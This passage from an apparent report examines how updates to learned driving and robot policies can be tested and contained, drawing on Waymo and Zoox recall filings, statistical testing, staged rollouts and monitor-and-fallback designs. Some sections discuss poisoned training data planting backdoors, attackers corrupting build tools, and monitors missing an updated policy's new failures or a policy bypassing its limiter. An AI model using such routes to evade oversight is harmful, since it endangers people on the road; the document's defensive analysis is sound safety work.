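A signature also does not prove that the new policy behaves safely. If poisoned recordings have corrupted the training, the manufacturer's own trainer produces the harmful weights and the manufacturer unknowingly signs them. The manufacturer can also unknowingly sign a policy that has lost the ability to yield at a crossing. In both cases the signature is valid because the cars receive the file that the company meant to send.

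The 2009 essay *Software recalls and quick fixes to safety-critical computers in robocars* proposed that several independent parties should sign each update, so that an attacker could not succeed by bribing or threatening just one of them. It also pointed out a weakness: five executives who sign an update all trust the same programmers, and an attacker could corrupt the tools that turn source code into a finished program. Suppose each signatory has a 1% chance of approving a harmful file. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five approve it is one in ten billion. If all five rely on the same report from the same team, the chance may be close to 1%, which is another example of a common-mode failure.

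The essay proposed that a separate team examine every change in the source code and that this team, not the developers, build the program. It also suggested that updates should spread more slowly, with each owner's participation, to give people time to spot malicious code. However, corrections for dangerous faults would then spread slowly too. Slower updates also give little protection against code set to activate on a certain date, because it may be on every car by then.

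Examining the source code is less useful for a learned policy. The code that runs the model may not have changed, and nobody can read millions of weights and find the ones that make a car ignore a cyclist. A second team could repeat the training, but random choices during training usually produce somewhat different weights, so a mismatch would not reveal tampering. If the team used the same poisoned recordings, it would reproduce the fault. To add real protection, each signatory would have to test the new policy's behavior on cases that the training team did not choose.

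## What do recorded software updates to cars and drones show?

Most public records of faulty software in driverless cars come from recalls and concern updates that companies prepared and issued themselves. Waymo's recall reports describe staff committees that reviewed incidents and decided how to respond. None of the reports describes new weights reaching cars without a person's approval, so they are not evidence about unreviewed machine-to-machine learning. They do show that a fleet is hard to correct even when engineers know about the fault and can reach every car.

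Cars rarely return to a garage for a software recall. The manufacturer files a Part 573 report with NHTSA and repairs the cars with an over-the-air update. Waymo filed four of its first six reports after it had finished the repairs. Waymo wrote the reports itself, so they are its own account of the faults.

### Two cars and one towed truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, at an angle that left part of it in the next lane. A Waymo car coming up behind in that lane hit the pickup at low speed. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo's software could wrongly predict the path of a vehicle towed at such an angle.

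Both cars had the same flaw, so a second car could hit the truck just as the first had. The report records no warning from the first car to the second, though a simple message might have prevented the second collision. The corrected software only began to reach cars nine days later, and it took until 12 January to reach all 444. The report lists no restriction on driving in the meantime. No later Waymo recall concerns a towed vehicle, but this is weak evidence that the fix worked, because Waymo considered the scene exceptionally rare.

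Two further recalls involved objects that the cars should have avoided. In May 2024, a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists a combination of conditions for such a collision, including that the car's perception system gave the pole a low "damage score" and the map had no hard road edge beside it. Waymo changed the software and the map, and all 672 cars had both changes 16 days after the crash.

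Waymo took much longer to address collisions with chains and gates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 cars, lists 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. The last happened while Waymo was still sending out the final update. Waymo claims that this update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but doesn't claim that it eliminated them.

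### School buses

Waymo's software has a feature that stops its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September 2025, Waymo sent most of its fleet a release that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how a car would then stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on past the extended stop arm. This was a regression in the strict sense, because the feature had not caused the problem until the new prediction method triggered it at the wrong time.

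The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and on 30 October a safety committee approved a hotfix (a correction sent outside the normal release schedule). After validation, Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The report covers 3,067 cars and lists 12 police citations, the last on 14 November, and no collisions. It mentions no interim restriction on driving near schools.

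Austin's school district told NHTSA about five more school bus violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). These violations do not prove that the fix failed, because some cars still had the old version until 17 November. The district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools when children were arriving or leaving.

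On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. This account is preliminary and comes from the federal accident investigators' report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026). The November update was meant to stop cars from setting off again to clear the way, but here a person's wrong answer led to the same offence.

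Waymo had said it believed the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. That may be true, since five other vehicles passed the same bus, but being better than human drivers is a low standard for the safety of the children getting on.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the school-bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a reading of the NHTSA document by the small news site Bot Mutiny, says the total number of these incidents is not public. Without that total, it is harder to judge how badly the finding reflects on the update.

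The periods before and after the fix also differ in length. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished the fix, and the inquiry came nearly a year later. If there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from ten to fewer than three. Waymo reports no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, though a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

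### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and drove in anyway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The fault was in the car's response rather than its sensors. The Washington Times (2026) adds that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio.

The same day, Waymo used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to bar its 3,791 cars from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Waymo had no permanent remedy when it filed the report on 6 May, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing one.

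The restriction did not end the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. In November, some of its cars stalled on flooded streets in San Francisco. The recall dealt only with faster roads, and weather limits protect a car only where the company expects water. The cars would not depend on forecasts if they reliably stopped at deep water.

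### Freeway construction zones

The freeway recall involved a fault that recurred after Waymo tried to fix it. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, five on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures and their response to them. On 18 May, after those changes, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with construction under way.

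NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that in the May incidents the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard. Better information about planned closures would not necessarily help with either problem. Elliot Slade, who rode through a construction zone in a Waymo car that month, told CBS News that the car sped up while police were in the distance.

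Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. It began installing new software on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and had updated all 3,871 cars by 29 June. The new version should recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

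Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes again in the autumn, and the company filed another recall in November. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an account of the filing on the car site AutoSpies, lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, explaining its freeway ban of 11 November, noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the ones in May. Waymo was still working on a remedy on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

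Public accounts don't give enough detail to tell whether the closed-lane recall covers somewhat different faults from the one in June, but any difference would hardly matter to the safety of road workers in a closed lane.

How soon a company can tell that a fix has failed depends on how the incidents are spread over time. The 12 school-bus citations came over 51 days, or about 1.6 a week. If they arrived independently and the fix had done nothing, the chance of two weeks without a citation would be about 4%, so two such weeks would be fairly good evidence of an improvement. But the 13 construction-zone incidents fell on only three dates. When incidents come in groups, a month without any is much weaker evidence, because the cars may not have met the conditions that cause them. The period of incidents listed in the November recall began about 14 weeks after freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

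### Smoke and hand signals

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled all of its driverless cars in July 2026 after one drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke on 20 June (Barmann, 2026, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*). The recall covered 105 vehicles (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). Zoox's fleet is much smaller than Waymo's, but a single incident again led to a recall of every car.

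Waymo's second recall in November 2026 concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. A human driver who loses sight of an officer still remembers the order to stop. Waymo began updating the fleet in mid-September and finished on 6 November, almost six months after the crash.

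Both faults would be hard to avoid by keeping cars away from certain places. A company can bar its cars from freeways, but it doesn't know which street will have a fire or a broken traffic light next week. It can send cars away once someone reports an emergency, but the first car may arrive before the company receives the report.

### Restrictions are faster than repairs

The table shows how long Waymo took to respond to each fault, measured from the first known incident or, for freeway construction, from the seven incidents of 18 May. It omits the closed-lane recall, which had no software remedy by 20 November.

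| Fault | First restriction | Updated software on all cars | Later incidents of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed vehicle | None reported | 32 days | None reported |
| Utility pole | None reported | 13 days, plus 3 for the map | None reported |
| Chains and gates | None reported | Over two years | None reported after the update |
| School buses | None reported | 56 days | Yes, from January 2026 at the latest |
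| Flooded roads | Same day | No final remedy when Waymo filed, after 16 days | Yes, in May and November 2026 |
| Freeway construction | Next day | 42 days | Yes, in October and November 2026 |
| Police hand signals | None reported | 182 days | None reported |

Waymo's restrictions took effect within a day, while software repairs took from about two weeks to more than two years. Restrictions are faster because they only keep the car out of a situation it handles badly, such as freeway driving. A repair requires changing how the car behaves in that situation and checking what else has changed.

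Waymo can restrict its cars so quickly partly because it owns all of them. A company that has sold its cars to the public would have to disable a feature that owners had paid for, perhaps on cars far from home or without a connection.

Restrictions also reduce revenue and service, so companies are under pressure to lift them, and each time they do, they rely on the repair. Waymo eased its freeway restrictions after April's changes and again after June's software update, and more cars entered closed lanes both times. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) counts the November halt as Waymo's second freeway pause since it began freeway service in 2025. Including the April restrictions, it was the third time in about seven months that Waymo had limited freeway driving because of construction zones.

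### What recall records leave out

The records rarely show whether a model was involved, let alone whether anyone retrained it. The form has a space for the cause of the defect, but in all six of Waymo's reports through June 2026 it is blank or marked "NR", for "not reported". Some causes appear elsewhere in the reports, but only in general terms. For example, "improved recognition" of construction zones could mean that Waymo retrained a model on recordings from the 13 cars, which would be fleet learning under human review, or that an engineer changed one threshold. The changed "method" of prediction in the school-bus report is equally unclear.

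Only one of the six recall reports, the school-bus report, identifies a release that introduced the problem, so the six contain one documented case of an update that made cars worse. The other five cover software going back to 17 March 2022 and don't trace the fault to any particular release. The software may have had these weaknesses all along, and they may have appeared as the fleet drove more miles in more places.

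WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026) undercounted Waymo's recalls, describing the one in June 2026 as the company's fourth in 28 months. The filings show six in that time: two in 2024, two in 2025 and two by June 2026. Two more in November 2026 brought the total to eight.

The number of cars in each Waymo recall mostly reflects the size of the fleet rather than the seriousness of the fault. The first recall covered 444 cars, and the two latest covered 4,488 each. In each of the six reports, Waymo estimated that 100% of the listed cars had the defect, as one would expect of cars that share software.

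A recall also depends on someone noticing a fault and the company deciding to report it. Waymo filed the towed-truck recall after discussing the crashes with NHTSA five times. The bus in the January case had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arm, but nothing similar records how closely a car passes a cyclist. A company that reports minor faults promptly may therefore have more recalls than a less careful one.

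The largest gap in the public record is the harm that updates prevented. Suppose a fleet would have hit ten gates next year with its old software, and an update prevents nine of those collisions. The record will include only the one remaining collision, which makes the update look like a failure. The record also leaves out faulty versions that testers caught before release and most updates that worked. Without the total number of updates, nobody can calculate from recalls how often an update goes wrong.

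The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road. This suggests that Waymo's updates have not made the cars worse overall, but it doesn't show which updates helped, and the rate could also fall because the cars drive on different roads. Staged rollouts would allow a better comparison. For 12 days in November 2025, some Waymo cars had the school-bus hotfix and others did not. If Waymo published the miles and school-bus encounters for each version, outsiders could compare the two, although 12 days might be too short to detect a change in how often a rare event happens.

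Drones have no equivalent public record, because NHTSA's recall system covers only motor vehicles. Small-drone pilots have to report only serious accidents, so a bad update that makes a drone land early or drift off its route may never become public. The record of updates is therefore mostly about cars, and largely about one company that owns its whole fleet. A drone operator could ground its aircraft as quickly as Waymo stopped its cars from using freeways, but drones already in the air would have to land with the faulty software.

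## Can an update be shown to be safe before it is released?

Waymo validated its school-bus hotfix before installing it, and its cars still passed stopped school buses afterwards. Tests can show fairly quickly whether an update has made common failures much more frequent, but deaths are so rare that no company can drive far enough between updates to find out whether they have become much more frequent.

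### How many miles would be enough?

Suppose a car has some kind of failure, such as a fatal crash, at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of driving m miles without one is

P(no failures) = e^(−rm)

To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, a car with a rate of r must have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

e^(−rm) ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3/r

RAND, an American research institute, published the best-known version of this calculation in 2016. It used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 3,800 cars, about the size of Waymo's in mid-2026, would need about 480 days to cover that distance if each car drove 150 miles a day. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to 4.74 divided by the rate, or 435 million miles.

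Waymo updated its whole fleet in June 2026 and again between September and November, so no version stays in use for close to 480 days. The company's fleet had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in total through June 2026, which is close to RAND's figure, but those miles were driven on many versions of the software. If the whole fleet used one version for a month without a death, it would drive about 17 million miles, which would show only that the version's death rate was less than 16 times the human rate.

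Those are also miles driven after release. A test fleet of 100 cars would need 50 years to drive 275 million miles.

Common failures are much easier to test for. Human drivers in the Insurance Institute's study had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, so 740,000 miles without such a crash would show a lower rate, and 100 cars could drive that far in seven weeks. A car as good as Waymo's would probably have about one crash over that distance, so a realistic test has to allow for a few crashes and run longer. Companies can use the rate of less serious events to estimate the risk of death, but only if an update affects both in a similar way. An update that stops cars from bumping into gates but makes them worse at detecting pedestrians at night would lower the crash count but could kill more people.

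### When do old miles count?

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test miles support a claim about reliability only if the car drove them with the same version of the software that the claim is about. Under this rule, every retraining resets the count to zero, however small the change.

Bayesian methods let an assessor keep some of the old evidence. The assessor starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and revises it as test results come in. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests basing the prior on evidence such as the soundness of the design and the quality of the development process. High initial confidence can greatly reduce the testing needed, so an overconfident assessor may approve a system after hardly any tests. Conservative Bayesian inference limits this danger because the assessor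 commits to only a few beliefs and assumes the worst about everything else.

For example, suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios, and wants to show that it fails in no more than 1 in 1,000. The worst case consistent with that belief has an 80% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just above 1 in 1,000, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. After n scenarios without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

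C = 0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

This gives 83% after 200 scenarios and reaches 95% after about 1,730. The 3/r rule, which uses no prior, requires 3,000.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends the method to include driving from before a change. It keeps the numbers above and adds one more belief, a 90% confidence that the car is no worse after the change than before it. With 200 failure-free scenarios since the change, adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from before it raises the reported worst-case confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. The 1,000 old scenarios have about the same effect as 120 new ones. The exact figures need some caution, because the paper omits the proof and the formula above gives 83%, not 84.4%, without the old scenarios.

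Collecting more evidence from before an update eventually stops helping to show that the updated car is safe. In the worst case, the assessor's remaining 10% doubt is that the update made a safe car unsafe, and no amount of earlier driving can rule that out.

In Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' example, the season changes from winter to summer but the software stays the same. Difficult scenarios fall from 14% of the total to 9%, so it is reasonable to believe that the car will do no worse. The researchers leave software updates to future work. Retraining gives no such simple reason for confidence, as Li and colleagues' driving simulations showed. An assessor who wants to use the 90% figure for a retrained model would have to justify it by comparing the two versions.

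Safety evidence gathered before an update is most useful when the update changes only one part of the system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each component a contract that lists the conditions the component assumes and the requirements its outputs must meet. If a new pedestrian detector still meets its contract, engineers may need to retest only the detector and can keep their evidence about the planner and the brakes. The contract has to cover timing as well as accuracy. *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (Bhattacharjee and Shi, 2025) notes that a new pedestrian classifier can change when messages reach the planner, and so change the car's path. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering has no separate components that could have their own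 contracts, so retraining it can affect any part of the driving.

### Replay, simulation and shadow mode

Bhattacharjee and Shi describe how operators test an update in practice. After basic checks of the code, engineers replay recorded sensor data through the new software, run it in simulation, and let it run passively on real vehicles. The update then goes to a small group of vehicles before the rest of the fleet.

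Replay takes the least work of these regression tests, because engineers can reuse a recording of every known failure for each new version. But a recording is only valid for the actions the old car took. If the old car braked and the new version would have moved left, no camera recorded the view from the left-hand lane. The tests also become less useful if engineers keep retraining a model until it passes the same 500 recordings, because they are partly fitting the model to those recordings. They need to hold some back for the final check.

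In simulation, the new model's actions do affect what happens next, and engineers can simulate a child running into the road 10,000 times, at different speeds and in different light. If the car stops every time, the 3/r rule puts its failure rate in the simulation below 3 in 10,000. The rate on real roads could be higher, because real children may move differently and the simulated camera images may lack glare from a wet road. Engineers can also only simulate scenes they think of, and few would have thought of a pickup towed backwards at an angle.

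Shadow mode avoids both problems by using real traffic. The new model receives live sensor data while the old model controls the vehicle, and software records where the two disagree. A whole fleet can take part, so the new model can be tested on 570,000 miles of driving a day before release without exposing anyone to its mistakes.

This works well for perception. If the new detector misses a cyclist that the old one and the laser sensor both found, the record shows it. Driving decisions are harder to judge, because the other people in the record were responding to what the old model did. Suppose the new model would have pulled out at a junction where the old one waited. The record may show a four-second gap in the traffic, but not whether the approaching driver would have slowed down.

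*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same difficulty with safety monitors. If a monitor makes a car brake and nothing bad happens, that doesn't prove the braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, sometimes including how other road users would have responded, and the answer depends on the model they use. They therefore have to return to simulation for the cases where shadow mode is least informative.

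Shadow mode also hides errors that build up. If a new model that steers slightly too far towards the kerb were driving, the car would be closer to the kerb a second later and the model would have to correct its course. In shadow mode, the old model keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the new one is never tested on the results of its own steering. The method is weaker still for robot arms, because the only way to find out whether a proposed grip would hold a carton is to try it.

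### Staged rollout

A staged rollout is the first test in which the new model's actions have real consequences. Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend first updating a small, representative group of vehicles and comparing them with vehicles still running the old version. If a safety measure differs between the two groups by more than chance would explain, software stops the rollout. Otherwise the update spreads to a city and then to several cities.

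The main limitation is the small size of the first group to receive an update. If 100 cars each drove 150 miles a day and had Waymo's rate of 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, they would have about one crash every 52 days. If an update doubled the rate, they would have one every 26 days, and the company might not notice for months. Among 3,800 cars, the same change would raise the monthly total from about 22 to 44, which is easy to see, but the company would see it only after every car had the update.

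Companies therefore also watch more frequent events such as hard braking. If the old version brakes hard once every 1,000 miles, the 100 cars together would do so about 15 times a day, and a doubling of that rate would show up within days. This measure has the weakness described earlier, because an update can reduce hard braking by making a car slower to respond to real hazards.

A start without serious crashes is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the 100 cars drive for 30 days without a serious crash, they have covered 450,000 miles, and by the 3/r rule the rate could still be as high as 6.7 serious crashes per million miles. At that rate, the full fleet would have almost four a day. This is far worse than anyone would expect from earlier testing, but the 30 days alone do not rule it out. Salako and Muhammad summarise a more careful approach called confidence bootstrapping.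 The company uses its failure-free driving so far to make a cautious prediction for a limited period ahead, and bases each step of the deployment on that prediction.

The first group can also be too small to reveal problems that arise only when many vehicles are involved, such as the backlog of requests in the San Francisco blackout. A rollout in June cannot show how a new version drives in snow.

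Bhattacharjee and Shi favour frequent, small updates over rare, large ones because engineers can trace a fault more easily and corrections reach the cars sooner. That is a strong argument for urgent fixes, but frequent updates leave less time to test each version. In the AgiBot experiments, updates came too quickly for a staged rollout.

Before a vehicle activates an update, it can run a final set of checks. Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend checking that the package is compatible with the hardware, that the model responds quickly enough and that it meets accuracy thresholds. They also recommend installing code, maps, calibrations and models together or not at all, since a planner built for a new map format may behave unsafely with an old map. These checks are good at catching a broken or mismatched installation, but they are too brief to find a rare driving fault.

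### Keeping retraining inside a certified region

All of these tests examine a model after retraining. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a way to limit the retraining in advance. The method first finds a region of weights in which every model meets a chosen requirement, then keeps the retraining inside that region.

The simplest region is a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. Suppose a model brakes in a certain scene if the score 2w₁ − w₂ is positive, and its weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, so the score is 1.5. If each weight may move by up to 0.4, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.3, so every model in the box brakes in that scene. If retraining produces w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.9, the score falls to −0.3 and the car would no longer brake. The method then moves w₁ back to its lower limit of 0.6,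 which raises the score to 0.3.

A real network has many layers, so the software passes the limits through one layer after another. For each test example, it calculates the lowest score the right answer could get anywhere in the box and the highest score each wrong answer could get. If the right answer's lowest score is above the highest score of every wrong answer, every model in the box classifies that example correctly. The software then tries to make the box as large as possible, with a penalty when the worst-case performance falls below the required level. The largest box was not always the most useful, because the software tended to widen the limits on weights that hardly affected the output. The researchers therefore save several boxes as the software enlarges them and choose among them during retraining.

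The guarantee holds for any new data and any training method, so even poisoned recordings could not push average accuracy on the old task below the certified level. They could still create a backdoor, because the certificate covers typical examples of the old task, not ones that contain an attacker's signal.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of model:

| Task | Part of the model that the method certified |
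|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits, two new digits at a time | A whole small network, with two convolutional layers and one further layer |
| Recognising objects in small photographs, two new classes at a time | Only the classifier at the end of an 18-layer network |
| Detecting hate speech and judging sentiment in text | Only one linear layer, on top of a frozen language model |

In every case, the method certified accuracy on earlier tasks. It generally prevented forgetting about as well as other methods did, and it also guaranteed a minimum accuracy, which most of them don't. Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

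None of the experiments involved a vehicle or a robot, and the method will probably be difficult to apply to them. The calculated limits become looser as networks get deeper and wider, so the method may leave the early layers almost no room to change. Restricting the weights to a narrow range can also stop the model from learning. In one digit experiment, accuracy on the second task was only 20% with the basic method. It rose to 73% when the researchers used some data from that task in advance to decide which weights should be free to move. A company retraining a car for a newly discovered situation may have little such data.

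The guarantee also depends on how many test examples stand behind it. For a property such as accuracy, the measured worst case must beat the requirement by a margin of

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

where N is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 examples and β at 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million examples. A driving failure that occurs once in a million scenes is much smaller than either margin, so a certificate for average accuracy could leave it undetected. The method could still be useful for a narrower requirement, such as braking correctly in a fixed set of critical scenes, if researchers can make it work on networks large enough to drive.

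### Revising the safety case

No single test is enough, so a company has to explain how its tests together justify a release. It can do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. An update can invalidate this argument because some of the evidence, though still accurate, describes software that the cars no longer run.

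*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to the driving system of Wayve, a British company that uses a single neural network for all driving tasks. The method breaks the claim that the car is safe into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. It also records defeaters, specific reasons why a claim might be false. Engineers have to answer each defeater or openly accept the remaining risk.

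The Wayve study provides a template for handling changes after deployment. Engineers first carry out an impact assessment to identify the hazards and functions that the change could affect. They then run regression tests, verify the system again in simulations and selected scenarios, and update the requirements and the safety case. The study does not follow a real update through these steps, so it does not show how much work they take or whether they would catch a bad release. The size of the safety case could be a problem, since a complete one has at least 150 parts. When the system is a single network, it is also hard to argue that retraining leaves any of the driving evidence unaffected.

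UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, adds a way to check whether a claim still holds after release. It uses safety performance indicators, which the trade publication AutoVision News describes as measurements paired with thresholds. For example, people might accept one car in a billion running over its owner's foot when summoned from a parking space, but one in a hundred would clearly require a change. The manufacturer sets the threshold somewhere in between. The standard also requires the manufacturer to keep collecting data and updating the safety case after deployment.

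The table applies both ideas to an update like Waymo's school-bus release. The details are hypothetical.

| Part of the safety case | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The car stays stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out | Unchanged |
| Defeater | The car may not detect the stop arm | Also: the new prediction method may wrongly conclude that the car is blocking the bus |
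| Evidence | Tests with the old prediction method | New tests that combine the new prediction method with the feature that clears the way |
| Indicator | At most 1 violation in 10,000 encounters | Same threshold, with a new count for the new version |

The second defeater is the important one. It came from how an existing feature used the predictions, so checking only whether the new prediction method was more accurate would not reveal it. The impact assessment has to trace every part of the software that uses the changed output.

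The indicator is slow to confirm that a violation rate is below 1 in 10,000, because the 3/r rule requires 30,000 encounters without a violation. If each of 3,800 cars met a loading school bus once every ten school days, that would take 79 school days, or nearly half a school year. The indicator can reveal a problem much sooner, because three violations in the first thousand encounters would be strong evidence that the rate was higher than claimed.

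### Testing the policy with its monitor and fallback

Many designs do not rely on the learned policy alone. Zheng and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a monitor checks the policy's behaviour and can hand control to a simpler, verified controller, the fallback, which might brake or make a drone hover. People are harmed if the policy does something dangerous and either the monitor misses it or the fallback fails. If p is the chance of a dangerous action, d the share of these that the monitor detects, and f the share of detected cases in which the fallback works, the chance of harm is

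p × (1 − d × f)

Suppose a car's old policy chooses a dangerous action in 1 of 10,000 scenes, the monitor detects 95% of these, and the fallback works 99% of the time. Harm would follow in about 6 scenes per million. Now suppose an updated policy makes half as many dangerous choices, but they look different from the old ones, so the monitor detects only 60% of them. Harm would then follow in about 20 scenes per million. The update would make the car more than three times as dangerous, even though a test of the policy alone would show half as many dangerous choices.

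Testing the three parts separately and multiplying the results would not solve this, because d and f depend on the policy. A monitor fitted to the old policy may miss the new one's mistakes, and the fallback is proven safe only within certain limits. If engineers proved that the fallback could stop a car from 40 mph on a wet bend, and the new policy takes the bend at 50 mph, the proof no longer applies, even though the fallback is unchanged.

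The record of a combined test must also distinguish false alarms from missed hazards. Suppose a monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions. Those errors could cause four collisions if they are missed hazards, but only a few unnecessary stops if they are false alarms. Salako and Muhammad show that assessments based on records without this detail can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

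A sound release test runs the new policy, the monitor and the fallback together, with the same thresholds the vehicles will use. It must also include scenes that force the fallback to take over, because a good policy triggers it too rarely for ordinary driving to test it much.

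## What protects people if a bad update gets through?

Some bad updates will pass every release test. People then depend on a simpler component that the update cannot change, and that can limit or override the actions the learned policy proposes. In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, a Panasonic paper that reports no experiments, Ando proposes letting cloud software suggest plans while a controller on the robot keeps the final authority to stop.

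Engineers call the combination of policy, monitor and verified fallback the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), they originally proposed it for safely testing complex new controllers and for replacing control software on running systems. Zheng and colleagues point out that the fallback doesn't have to do the policy's job. For a phone-packing robot, it only has to stop the arm without hurting anyone, which is much easier to verify than packing phones.

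### One control cycle

A robot arm might repeat this cycle 100 times a second:

1. The policy receives camera images and proposes a movement, such as swinging a carton towards a shelf at 2 metres per second.
2. The monitor, using a separate laser scanner, finds the nearest person 1 metre away and calculates that the arm may move at no more than 0.9 metres per second.
3. The switch passes on a proposal that is within the limit, slows one that is too fast, and rejects one that is unsafe at any speed.
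4. After a rejection, the fallback brakes the arm and holds it still until the monitor finds that work can resume.

The policy must have no other connection to the motors, or it could bypass the limit. Proposals also need to expire. Ando gives 500 milliseconds as an example expiry time, in which a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres.

### A robot near a worker

The limit of 0.9 metres per second comes from the separation distance, with the safety margins that the earlier calculation left out. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the full formula from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots:

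S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first three terms come from the earlier formula: S_h for the person's approach, S_r for the robot's travel before it brakes, and S_s for its stopping distance. C is how far part of the body can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. For a robot moving at 2.5 metres per second and a person walking at 1.6, Himmelsbach and colleagues calculate a distance of 2.92 metres, even without C, Z_d and Z_r.

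A monitor can also use the formula in reverse, to find how fast the robot may move at the current distance. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses this approach. If the robot brakes at a constant rate a, the highest safe speed is

v_max = √(v_h² + (a·t_r)² + 2a(S − M)) − a·t_r − v_h

where S is the current distance, v_h is the person's speed, t_r is the reaction time and M is the total margin for C, Z_d and Z_r. The table applies this to the arm from the earlier example, which reacts in 0.1 seconds and then takes 0.3 seconds to stop from 1 metre per second. The person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the margin is 0.2 metres.

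| Distance to the person | Highest safe speed of the arm |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.90 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.43 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.90 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.38 m/s |
| 0.36 m or less | 0 |

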